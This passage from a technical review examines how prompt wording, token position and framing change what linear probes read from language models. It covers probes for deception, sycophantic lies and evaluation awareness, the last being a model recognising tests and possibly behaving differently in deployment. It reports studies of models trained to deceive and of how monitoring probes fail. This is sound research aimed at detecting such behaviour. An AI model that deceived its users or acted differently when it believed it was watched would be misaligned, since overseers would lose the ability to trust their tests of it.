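|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Stereotypes | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Grammar | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Theory of mind | 0.15 | 0.22 |

Some of the correlation for output tokens may be automatic. If the probe reads the generated "yes" or "no", that word's embedding already identifies the model's answer, so the probe could match the model's accuracy without using anything the layers compute. Output-token probes agreed with the model's answers most in the early layers, which fits this explanation.

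### Blocking the instruction

Waldis and colleagues then put the instruction first and stopped later tokens from attending to it:

| Attention to the instruction blocked for | Model accuracy | Input-token probe | Output-token probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All later tokens | −58.0 points | −0.8 | −3.0 |
| Input tokens only | −4.0 points | −0.8 | little change |

Most of the 58-point drop probably comes from the answer format, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that instructions act on the output. The model's accuracy fell from about 66% to about 8%. Guessing "yes" or "no" at random would get about half the items right, so most of the answers must have been neither. Waldis and colleagues acknowledge this confound and treat the drop as an upper bound. The output-token probes lost just 3.0 points of accuracy when the usual answer words had largely disappeared, which counts against the idea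 that these probes only read the answer word.

Replacing the instruction with an irrelevant one, about how many times the letter "a" occurs, gave clearer evidence of the asymmetry. Probe accuracy fell by 10.0 points at the output tokens and 2.0 at the input tokens. But the information at the output tokens doesn't always change when behaviour does. Instructions that reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no" cut the models' accuracy by up to 20.9 points but changed probe accuracy only slightly at either position.

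The effect also depends on the task. Blocking attention from the input tokens to the instruction lowered accuracy by 13 points on grammar but raised it by 6 points on the theory-of-mind task.

The stability of the input tokens is less surprising when the text comes first, because its tokens then cannot attend to the instruction. The study shows that letting them attend to an instruction makes little difference to how well a linear probe performs on them.

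This fits the emotion results, where a long instruction placed before the text produced nearly the same curves as no instruction. In both studies, a researcher who reads the text's own tokens would conclude that the prompt hardly matters, but one who reads the position where the model gives its answer, with the same models and prompts, could conclude that the prompt changes the representation substantially.

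The result may not apply to a behaviour like brevity. Waldis and colleagues label whether the text is grammatical, which doesn't depend on the prompt. A label such as "the prompt requests a short answer" describes the request itself, and tokens after the request can easily contain information about it. The study also compares arrangements of full instructions and examples, so it gives no direct evidence about bare cues. All its answers are single tokens, and the pattern could differ in longer responses.

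### Where the informative word stands

Moving a word within the prompt can change the decoding score even when the readout position stays the same. Ghosh and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*, asked models to rate how concrete a given noun was on a scale from 1 to 5. They trained a small neural network to predict human ratings from the vector at the prompt's last token. The correlation between predicted and human ratings was about 0.98 when the noun was the final word and about 0.80 ± 0.10 when several other words followed it.

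Ghosh and Jiang attribute the difference to models giving priority to recent context. Two other things may contribute. The human raters judged each word in isolation, so a lower correlation could mean that the model had adjusted the word's meaning to its context, as it should for "window of opportunity". The 25,000 sentences also contain only 15,853 different nouns, so the same noun can occur in both training and test sentences. A network reading the noun's own position, or the one just after it, may identify the word and output the rating it learned in training.

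All three explanations are a problem for comparisons between prompt families. A bare cue can be next to the readout position, while the key word of an instruction may be twenty tokens away. A probe could then score higher for the cue because of the cue's position, even if the model responds to both requests the same way.

### Whole answers and last words

Researchers who average over the model's response face a related problem, because prompts also change how responses look. A 2026 experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct shows how much this can matter. It trained probes to detect deception on 287 role-playing responses and tested them on 912 responses to multiple-choice questions, some of which were deliberately wrong. One probe used the average over the whole response, and another used the average over its last four tokens. The test responses came in their original form, with reasoning, and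 in a fixed template that kept only a sentence stating the chosen answer. The AUROCs were:

| Tokens averaged | Original response | Fixed template | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The same rewriting raised one score and lowered the other. The two changes differ by 0.400, with a 95% interval of 0.350 to 0.448.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of format, because the template also removed the reasoning on which the deception labels were based, and each average had its own trained probe. The result also comes from one small model reading text it had not written. In an exploratory run on Gemma-2-9B, the template made almost no difference to the whole-response score. Both probes also failed on the rewritten responses, ranking honest answers above deceptive ones. Comparing prompt families by averaging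 over their responses would still be risky. "Brief:" might produce a fragment and a full instruction a complete sentence, and that difference alone could change the probe's score.

### Aligning positions across prompt families

The simplest remedy is to put every request first and to end every prompt with the same text:

| Prompt family | Aligned prompt |
|---|---|
| Bare cue | "Brief. Question: Why is the sky blue? Answer:" |
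| Full instruction | "Reply in one short sentence. Question: Why is the sky blue? Answer:" |
| Demonstration prompt | "Question: What is rust? Answer: Iron oxide. Question: Why is the sky blue? Answer:" |
| No request | "Question: Why is the sky blue? Answer:" |

The word "blue" and the final colon are now comparable positions in all four families. Both come after any request. In a model that adds no position vector to its embeddings, a probe on the final colon must have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 at the embedding layer. Any other value means that the prompts do not end in the same token. The same holds at "blue" if the questions are identical across the groups.

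In chat models, the template can give different prompts the same ending. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) uses activations from two template tokens in Gemma-3-27B, the marker that ends the user's turn and the marker that names the next speaker. Papers that read activations from the template should name the exact token, because the end of the instruction and the end of the template can differ a lot.

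In the aligned prompts, the cue and the instruction both end just before "Question:", so their key words are at similar distances from the colon. If the prompt families must also be the same length, neutral filler should go at the beginning, because filler between the request and the question would increase that distance.

When averaging over tokens, it is safest to include only those in the question. The question is worded the same way in every family, and averaging over it alone leaves out the cue, whose share of a whole-prompt average shrinks as the prompt gets longer.

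When the wording has to vary, researchers can match tokens by their role. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) does this for factual questions. In a question about the capital of South Carolina, it marks "South Carolina" and "capital" as the exact question tokens and "Columbia" as the exact answer token, wherever they occur. Matching by role works less well for brevity, which has no single answer token. Researchers can instead place the same written answer after every prompt and read the same word in each. Any difference between the prompt families must come from the prompt, but the probe no longer measures an answer the model generated itself.

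Reading several positions is better than searching for the best one in each family, because separate searches make a chance difference in onset more likely. If an instruction delayed the onset at the final colon but left it unchanged at "blue", the delay would be specific to the position where the model prepares its answer. A claim that the instruction changed how the model processed the question would need other evidence.

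## Whether a probe trained on one prompt family works on another

Most of the layer curves above come from refitted probes, which are trained separately for each kind of prompt. If one probe scores well on bare cues and another on full instructions, the request is decodable in both families, but the model may represent it along a different direction in each. A researcher can test for this with a frozen probe, by training it on cues and then applying it to instructions without changing its weights.

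### One frozen probe in two dimensions

Suppose a layer's vectors have only two entries, and a researcher computes a difference-in-means direction of (2, 0) from the bare-cue prompts. A threshold of 2 is halfway between the two cue scores.

| Prompt family | Vector with request | Vector without request | Frozen probe's scores | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare cue | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | 4 and 0 | 1 | 100% |
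| Bare cue after filler text | (5, 0) | (3, 0) | 10 and 6 | 1 | 50% |
| Full instruction | (0, 2) | (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Negated instruction | (−2, 2) | (0, 0) | −4 and 0 | 0 | 50% |

A probe refitted to any one of these families would classify it perfectly. The frozen probe's accuracy drops to 50% in three of them, for a different reason in each. Filler moves both vectors by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same and only the threshold is wrong. The full instruction changes the second entry, which the probe doesn't use. The negated instruction moves the first entry the opposite way, which reverses the ranking. If a study reports only accuracy, readers can't distinguish these cases.

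### How far a direction can turn

A frozen probe can still work on a new prompt family if its direction differs somewhat from the best one for that family. If the activations vary equally in every direction, an angle θ between the two directions reduces the separation between the groups from d′ to d′·cos θ. With d′ = 3, the earlier formula AUROC = Φ(d′/√2) gives 0.98 at 0°, 0.96 at 35°, 0.86 at 60° and 0.50 at 90°.

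In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on base models to detect harmful requests, then applied them to distilled and instruction-tuned successors. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had turned by 17° to 35°, yet the AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on a test set whose safe prompts contain alarming words. On a second test set, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, so part of what transferred was probably sensitivity to alarming language.

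Directions can also stay close when the prompt changes. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) computed difference-in-means directions for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as honesty and deception, from stories expressing one or the other. They presented the same stories in five formats, including the story alone, as a user's message, and as the assistant's reply to a request that named both concepts. In Qwen3-8B at layer 24, the average cosine similarity between formats was 0.92 to 0.97 (angles of about 14° to 23°). The pair contrasting written-out reasoning with bare answers was one of the least stable, but still had similarities of 0.91 to 0.94 across three models.

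This is good evidence that the surrounding prompt need not change a direction much, but the conditions favoured that result. The concepts were expressed in the stories, both sides of each pair had the same format, and the researchers averaged over story tokens only. When a study compares "Brief:" with a full instruction, the words that express the label change too.

*Causality ≠ Invariance* reports a counterexample in which function vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, even when the researchers used only attention heads that mattered in every format. Multiple-choice questions also require the model to compare options, which may account for part of the difference.

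### The training prompt in deception probes

The wording used to train a deception probe can matter far more than the layer it reads. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* trained 2,000 probes to distinguish honest from dishonest system prompts, varying four choices, and scored them all on the same held-out examples of honest and deceptive answers. An analysis of variance attributed the differences in AUROC to each choice as follows:

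| Choice | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of system prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens averaged | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The Gemma probes used only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42, so the small share for layer doesn't mean that depth is unimportant in general. A sweep that included the first few layers could easily have given depth a larger share. The 70.6% also describes variation in the probes, because the test examples stayed the same, whereas in the emotion experiments the prompt changed the probe's input activations.

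The default pair of prompts told the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person. A probe trained on this pair had an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten deception datasets, ranging from 0.374 to 0.984. Probes trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. So the honest and deceptive examples were almost perfectly separable, but usually not along the direction found with the default prompts. The retrained probes may have used any difference between the examples, so their scores don't prove that the model represents deception itself.

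The researchers conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive, and that different prompts select different intents. This could explain why the factual statements mattered so little. But the default probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction, which suggests that it was partly detecting pretence or role-play. Both default prompts contain the word "pretend", so that word alone can't distinguish them, but playing a deceptive person may require more invention than playing an honest one.

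### When wordings without a cue word begin to match

Jayabahu tested transfer between wordings more directly, using five pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, one of which had no contrasting cue words. He also trained a probe on each pair alone and scored it on each of the others.

At layer 8 of Gemma-2-9B, probes trained on one pair with cue words had an average AUROC of 0.948 on the other such pairs, but only 0.497 on the pair without them. By layer 20, all 20 combinations scored at least 0.962. Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48 layers, showed a similar rise. These are the average scores on the pair without cue words:

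| Layer | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.507 | 0.540 | 0.569 | 0.620 | 0.999 | 0.860 | 0.806 |

A probe retrained on the pair without cue words would probably succeed at much earlier layers, because the two instructions still differ in wording. The direction that the wordings share from the middle layers on is much more likely to represent what the instruction means than the direction a retrained probe finds in early layers, but five wordings are too few to establish that it does.

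Even a probe that transfers well may detect the instruction without predicting the behaviour. Jayabahu also tested whether the probes could distinguish lies from truthful answers when the model was instructed to lie but sometimes told the truth. For two held-out wordings in Gemma, the AUROCs at the final layer were 0.607 and 0.080. The same probes had detected the deceptive instruction with AUROCs of 0.942 and 0.867.

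### A refitted probe that does worse than a frozen one

Refitting can also make a probe worse. In Jayabahu's secret-bit game, a probe trained only on ally trials may follow either the true bit or the prescribed answer, which are opposites on rival trials, and which one it follows can change with depth. In one run of the Gemma-2-9B model that had learned to deceive, probes trained on ally trials recovered the true bit on rival trials at earlier layers. The AUROC then fell to 0.354 at layer 26 and 0.008 at layer 27, and was 0.000 from layer 29 to the last layer. Probes trained on both kinds of trial showed no such fall. The reversal makes sense if the answer the model is about to give increasingly determines the last token's vector, because the model always lied on these rival trials, giving the opposite of the true bit.

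The reversal didn't happen in two other reward-trained models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. Their final-layer probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth.

Jayabahu then tested whether rewording the prompt could cause such a reversal by itself. He trained one probe on Llama-3.1-8B's ally trials under a reference instruction and froze it, then refitted a probe for each of 14 other wordings. On rival trials, the refitted probes had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while the frozen one stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For the wording with the largest gap, the frozen probe scored 0.986 and the refitted one 0.080. Both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so ordinary validation on ally trials would have given no reason to prefer either.

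The original direction still ranked the true bits almost perfectly with this wording, although Jayabahu's separate comparison showed that the activations differed between wordings. Someone who looked only at the refitted probes could miss this and conclude that the wording had reversed the model's representation of truth.

However, refitted probes are sometimes the better measure, because they can find information that the model represents in a new way. A frozen probe only tests whether the old direction still works. One trained on prompts that state the secret bit fell to 0.282 on prompts where the model had to infer the bit from a comparison, while refitted probes reached 1.000 by layer 24.

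### Finding a direction that works everywhere

When a probe trained on one prompt family fails on another, a different direction may still work in both. In the two-dimensional example, the direction (1, 2) ranks the prompts correctly in all four families, even though the frozen cue probe failed on two of the rankings.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found a similar pattern in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on one kind of truth, such as facts about the world, transferred well to others, such as logic and fiction. But they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model switches to an answer the user prefers. They also failed when the prompt asked for a dishonest person's statements. In that test, the researchers labelled true statements as the lies, because true statements violated the user's expectation. A probe trained on all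 the domains together did well on every one, about as well as the best individual probes.

They also found a way to predict which probes would transfer. The ordinary cosine similarity between two probes' weights explained only 56% of the variance in transfer performance. A version weighted by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test activations, explained 98%:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / √((w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

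This measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so differences between their weights have little effect on it along directions in which the activations barely vary. It's not very surprising that the correlation predicts transfer so well, since a probe whose scores closely track those of a nearly perfect probe trained on the test domain should also do well. The measure helps to explain a transfer result, but computing it requires labelled examples from the new domain to train the second probe.

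The success of the joint probe is weaker evidence of a common representation than it may seem. Let r₁ to r_k be the difference-in-means directions for k families. If none of them is a weighted sum of the others, there is always a direction w such that

w·r_i = 1 for every i

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a few measured directions will almost always meet this condition, even if the model uses a separate direction for each family, though variation within each class could still cause classification errors. A joint probe may therefore combine several family-specific directions. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility when they discuss why their general direction didn't improve the model's answers. Testing the probe on a family left out of training is a much harder test.

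### Unseen tasks and unseen instructions

Heo and colleagues ran that test for instruction-following. They used five types of instruction, such as including given keywords or ending with a set phrase, and combined each type with the same 100 writing tasks. A probe read the last token of the prompt and predicted whether the response would comply. These are the AUROCs for probes at layer 14 or 16:

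| Model | Unseen tasks | Unseen instruction type |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.88 | 0.55 |

The researchers suggest that the probes may have done poorly on unseen instruction types because each was trained on only four types. They expanded the data to 25 types with 20 tasks each, but transfer was still poor, and using later layers didn't help. They conclude that there may be no general direction for following instructions, because different types have different geometries.

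Alternatively, the probes may never have detected compliance very well. In the unseen-task test, all five types were in both the training and test data. If a model follows one type more often than another, a probe can predict compliance just by identifying the type. Suppose a model complies with 90% of keyword requests and 30% of requests for a set ending, with equal numbers of each. A probe that only identifies the type would then have an AUROC of 0.81. In a test on an unseen type, all the prompts are of the same type, so the same probe would have an AUROC of 0.5.

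Compliance rates varied in at least one model. Phi-3-mini followed every instruction about keyword frequency and also had the highest score on unseen tasks. It is unclear how much of the result this explains, but a comparison within each instruction type would help settle the question.

### Optimised prompts and padding

A frozen probe can also fail because a prompt has moved the activations for reasons unrelated to the label. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues, 2026) adapted Gemma-2-2B, without changing its weights, to label comments for toxicity, threats, insults and two other categories. It changed the model's prompt in three ways. GEPA used another language model to rewrite the instruction, prompt tuning added learned vectors to the input, and prefix tuning gave every attention layer learned vectors to attend to.

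Probes trained on the original prompt had F1 scores between 0.77 and 0.83 on that prompt, but between 0.16 and 0.73 on the adapted prompts. New probes trained on the adapted prompts scored between 0.74 and 0.80, so the labels were still about as decodable as before. F1 combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the probe finds.

The lowest scores suggest that the frozen probe's thresholds were badly off. About a third of the comments have no labels, and a probe gets a perfect score on each of these if it predicts none. A probe that never predicted a label would therefore score about 0.33. To score 0.16, the frozen probe must have assigned a label to at least half of the comments that had none.

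An adaptation changes the vector for comment x from h(x) to

h(x) + v + e(x)

where v is the average shift and e(x) is the part that differs between comments. A linear probe's score changes by w·v + w·e(x). The first term is the same for every comment, so it cannot affect AUROC, but it can push many comments across a fixed threshold and lower the F1 score.

To see what extra context does without any adaptation, the researchers added padding of matched length. This also degraded the transfer of the probes. They measured how much of the total squared displacement came from the average shift:

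| Change to the prompt | Layer 6 | Layer 18 |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | 96% | 64% |
| Prompt tuning | 97% | 57% |
| Prefix tuning | 98% | 68% |
| Padding | 95% | 48% |

A frozen probe can fail on a padded prompt even though padding adds no information about the task, so its failure doesn't show that a prompt has changed what the label means to the model. Ordinary instructions are also longer than cues, so a probe trained on "Brief:" could fail on full sentences because of their length alone.

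The adapted prompts may have done more than displace the activations. Aleksandrov and colleagues give no separate probe score for padding, so it may have affected the probe much less than some adaptations did. Padding also lowered the model's performance on the task, and about half of its displacement at layer 18 varied between comments. After they subtracted each condition's average vector, the cosine similarity with the original activations at that layer was 0.845 for padding, 0.702 for GEPA and 0.155 for prefix tuning. Prefix tuning clearly did much more than add a constant, but these figures cover the whole vector and don't show how much changed along the probe's direction. Reporting AUROC for the frozen probe, or subtracting each condition's average before applying it, would show how much of the failure came from the common shift.

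### When the form of deception is known in advance

Poor general transfer matters less when the user knows which type of deception to look for. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* also wrote honest and dishonest prompt pairs for 16 types of deception, including evasion, concealment and white lies, and trained probes on them. Using the best of these probes for each of the ten datasets raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797. A single probe chosen for its average performance on validation data reached 0.721.

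The largest gain was on questions where the model knew the facts but was under pressure to misstate them. A probe trained on prompts about dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697, compared with 0.374 for the default one. (Reversing the default probe's scores would have given 0.626, but nobody would know to reverse them without labelled examples.)

The researchers used test scores to pick the best probe for each dataset, so the 0.797 score is somewhat inflated. To check the selection, they repeated it using only half of each dataset. The chosen probe was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. This supports using labelled examples of the target behaviour to choose a probe, but doesn't show that a probe's name reliably indicates what it detects.

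To test the names, they generated new examples of each type, worded differently from the training prompts. The matching probe beat the default one on 12 of the 16 types and ranked in the top three on 8, compared with about 3 expected from random ranking. It was nearly perfect for evasion (0.999), hoaxes (0.993) and forgery (0.989), but many other probes also did well on those types, so the match didn't always explain the high score. The test examples also came from prompts that told the model whether to engage in the deception. A probe could therefore do well by detecting a request to be evasive, which would be missing if a model became evasive unprompted.

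## A case study: probes for whether a model knows it is being tested

Researchers have measured the effect of wording most thoroughly on probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested. A model that recognised a safety test could behave well during it and differently in deployment (ordinary use), which would make the test result a poor guide to its ordinary behaviour. Asking the model whether it thinks it is being tested isn't conclusive, because the question itself suggests a test. Using a probe avoids having to ask, but the researcher still has to choose prompts that represent "test" and "deployment".

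### Three studies with different trends

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built such probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. One training set contains two copies of questions like "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?", one answered "yes" and the other "no", with each answer given as a letter. At each layer, the probe is the direction between the two copies' mean activations at the answer letter. To score a new prompt, they projected every token's activation onto this direction and averaged the results.

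The researchers tested the probes on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half labelled as testing and half as deployment. The yes-or-no probe had an AUROC of 0.816 at layer 23 of 80. Six probes built from different training prompts ranged from 0.642 to 0.829, so wording already mattered in this first study. The researchers picked each probe's best layer on the same test prompts, which inflates the probes' scores a little. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.584, and a count of special characters gave 0.598. The researchers took the gap between these two scores and the yes-or-no probe's as evidence that the probe detects more than surface features.

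Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied the method to 15 models with between 0.27 and 70 billion parameters. They gave each model the score

score = max over layers ℓ of |AUROC_ℓ − 0.5|

Because the score uses an absolute value, a probe that ranks the prompts backwards counts as much as one that ranks them correctly. They report that the score rises with model size along a power law. They left the Qwen models out of this analysis because those scores didn't rise with size and peaked at unusual depths, and because of earlier reports that Qwen models had seen benchmark data in training. In a side test on GPT-OSS-20B, the score was much higher with the default chat template than with two alternatives.

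Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, put the Qwen models back in and tested more sizes within each family. These are the results for two of the three families, with depth as a fraction of the model's layers:

| Model | Peak AUROC | Depth of peak |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 |
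| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 |

In Gemma 2, the score falls as the models get larger, the opposite of the trend Chaudhary and colleagues reported. In Qwen2.5, it goes up and down. Manek puts more weight on the depths, which move from the last layers in small models to early layers in large ones. One suggested explanation is that large models represent a prompt's context more abstractly and do so in earlier layers. The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, since they tested different generations of Gemma and Llama.

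### A test's format and its purpose

A prompt can look like a test without being one. Benchmark questions tend to have a fixed layout, often with lettered options, while users mostly write free-form requests. A probe trained to separate the two might learn only the layout. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, therefore varied format and context separately:

| Format | Evaluation | Deployment |
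|---|---|---|
| Benchmark layout | Questions from the MMLU, ARC and GSM8K benchmarks | User requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Free-form | Opening lines of dialogues in MuTual, a benchmark of conversational reasoning | User requests from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations |

A standard probe trained on only two of these cells, the benchmark questions and the unmodified user requests, with their lengths matched. A paired probe trained on all four, so that the layout no longer gave away the label. Both used the last token in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This is the share of prompts that each probe classified as "evaluation" at layer 24:

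| Probe | Benchmark questions | MuTual lines | User requests | Rewritten requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Paired | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe classified almost every rewritten request as a test. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone, without the layout, had almost no effect, so formal language doesn't explain the error. The choice of layer doesn't explain it either, since the standard probe's error rate stayed between 94.3% and 94.6% at the five layers reported, from 8 to 31. The paired probe's error rate at those layers was between 4.8% and 7.2%. Someone comparing layers on the original data would have seen nearly perfect performance at every layer and missed the error.

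This is strong evidence that the standard probe detects layout, but weaker evidence that the paired probe detects evaluation. The paired probe had trained on examples from all four sources, and both deployment cells come from ShareGPT, so it could be recognising what ShareGPT users tend to ask about. The MuTual lines are also an odd stand-in for a conversational test. Each is the opening of a dialogue without the question that made it a test item, so the standard probe's 0% may be reasonable. Neither probe flagged any of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as evaluation. Devbunova acknowledges that the study uses proxy data and a single model, and doesn't claim that models lack evaluation awareness.

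### Thirty-six framings of the same tasks

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, kept the tasks fixed and varied only the framing text around them. Noël wrote six short paragraphs that announce an evaluation and six that describe ordinary deployment, which makes 36 pairs. For each pair, he placed each paragraph before the same task texts and computed a difference-in-means direction. He tested all 36 directions on the 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, using the same score as the earlier studies. The main comparison covers four Qwen2.5 models.

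One of the evaluation framings tells the model that human supervisors are watching the session. Here are the scores when this framing is paired with three different deployment framings:

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model serving requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
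| A private, everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Evaluation awareness seems to grow with model size under the agent framing and to shrink with the private chat, although the negative correlation comes almost entirely from the smallest model. Over all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, with 21 positive and 15 negative.

A correlation based on four models can easily be extreme by chance. To check how repeatable the trends were, Noël split the test prompts into random halves and computed each framing pair's trend separately in each half. The two sets of trends had a correlation of 0.776, which implies a reliability of about 0.874 for the full set of prompts. So for these four models, each pair's trend is fairly repeatable, and the differences between pairs aren't just noise from the choice of test prompts. This doesn't show whether a given pair's trend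 would hold for other models. Positive and negative correlations both appeared again in six Qwen3 models (−0.622 to +0.999) and four OLMo-2 models (−0.843 to +0.995), but in OLMo-2 83% were positive, so a researcher picking one pair at random would usually have found an upward trend.

The directions also depended on the framing. Across ten models from four families, directions from the same framing pair but different task texts had an average cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different framing pairs averaged 0.375, an angle of about 68°. Under the earlier formula, which assumes that activations vary equally in every direction, a rotation of that size would lower an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.79.

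The figure of 0.9995 is less impressive than it looks because the framing paragraphs are identical for every task, and a single task text was enough to produce a direction with a similarity of 0.9925 to the full one. Noël mostly averaged over the prompt's tokens, so the framing's own words contribute directly to the result. But the last token, which comes after the task, gave nearly the same contrast (0.984 within a pair and 0.352 across pairs). Scherbakov and colleagues found much higher similarities between prompt formats, but they kept the stories the same, while here the text that expresses "evaluation" changes.

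### How much of the score belongs to the model

Noël used generalizability theory to find out how far these scores can be used to compare models. Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed it for test scores that depend on who marks the test and which questions are in it. In this theory, the objects of measurement are the things being compared, and the facets are the conditions that could have been different. A generalizability study estimates how much of the variance comes from each facet and from their interactions. A decision study then uses those estimates to predict how reliable another design would be.

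A study of creativity ratings shows why it matters which facet a researcher repeats. Hass, Rivera and Silvia (2018), in *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking*, had three people rate the uses that 80 participants had thought of for a brick and a knife. Participants' relative standing depended much more on the object (a variance of 0.139) than on the rater (0.008). Reliability was 0.65, below the usual target of 0.80. Based on their estimates, adding raters without limit would raise it only to 0.71, while using four objects with the same three raters would raise it to 0.79.

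For probes, the objects of measurement are the models, and the facets are the framing pairs and the test items. A framing that adds the same amount to every model's score does no harm to a ranking. The problem is an interaction, as in these invented scores:

| | Framing pair A | Framing pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Model 2 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

More test items would make each of the four numbers more precise, but Model 1 would still score higher with pair A and Model 2 with pair B. Determining which model scores higher on average requires testing more framing pairs.

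The generalizability coefficient expresses this as a number between 0 and 1. For k framing pairs and n blocks of test items, it is

Eρ²(k, n) = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mw/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_res/(kn))

- σ²_m is the variance between models that remains after averaging over all framings and items.
- σ²_mw is the model-by-framing interaction (w stands for "wrapper", Noël's word for a framing pair).
- σ²_mi is the model-by-item interaction.
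- σ²_res is everything else that changes the ranking.

Suppose these are 1, 6, 0.5 and 1.5. The last four rows of the table all use 100 combinations of a framing pair and an item block:

| Framing pairs (k) | Item blocks (n) | Denominator | Eρ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 + 6 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 9 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 + 6 + 0.005 + 0.015 = 7.02 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 + 0.6 + 0.05 + 0.015 = 1.665 | 0.60 |
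| 25 | 4 | 1 + 0.24 + 0.125 + 0.015 = 1.38 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 + 0.06 + 0.5 + 0.015 = 1.575 | 0.63 |

The 6 in the denominator is divided by the number of framing pairs, so with one pair the coefficient cannot exceed 1/7, or 0.14, however many items there are. Items still matter once there are enough framings, which is why 25 pairs with four blocks do better than 100 pairs with one block.

In Noël's main experiment, differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the score. The model-by-framing interaction was 13.4 times as large as the model-by-item interaction. With a single framing pair and a single sample of items, as in most studies, the coefficient was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541 with the study's own number of items, and further if items were added too.

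The number of framings needed depends on how much the models really differ. Manek's published scores for the four Qwen models span 0.102, and if the true differences were that large, about nine framing pairs would give a coefficient of 0.80. But after averaging over all 36 pairs, Noël found a span of only 0.023. For OLMo-2, where the models differed more, the variances measured in those models gave an estimate of ten pairs. Both estimates assume independent pairs, but Noël's 36 pairs reuse the same twelve paragraphs. Treating them as independent would overstate the reliability of the whole design (0.629 instead of 0.257). An analysis that accounts for this reuse gives an estimate of 56 evaluation framings, again assuming the larger differences between models.

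The 0.8% shouldn't be taken as a constant, because it comes from four closely related models, and the same analysis gave 3.2% for Qwen3 and 13.1% for OLMo-2. It also depends on which framings count as interchangeable. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on applying the theory to ratings by language models, Kishore (2026) argues that a rewording should be treated as a different instrument if it changes what is being measured. Some of Noël's framings arguably do change what is being measured. An agent halfway through a job and a person's private chat are both deployment, but they differ in much more than wording, and a direction built from either will include some of that difference. Closer paraphrases would probably have agreed better. However, published studies haven't settled what a deployment prompt should describe, so the breadth of Noël's set may fairly reflect the range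 of prompts researchers could choose.

Smaller choices also had a large effect. Noël wrote 12 versions of the scoring procedure that all fit the published descriptions but differed in details such as which layers and tokens to include. When he added this choice to the analysis as a facet, it accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single source. During the project, a change in how the prompt file encoded line breaks reversed the sign of a main result.

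### What the test prompts can distinguish

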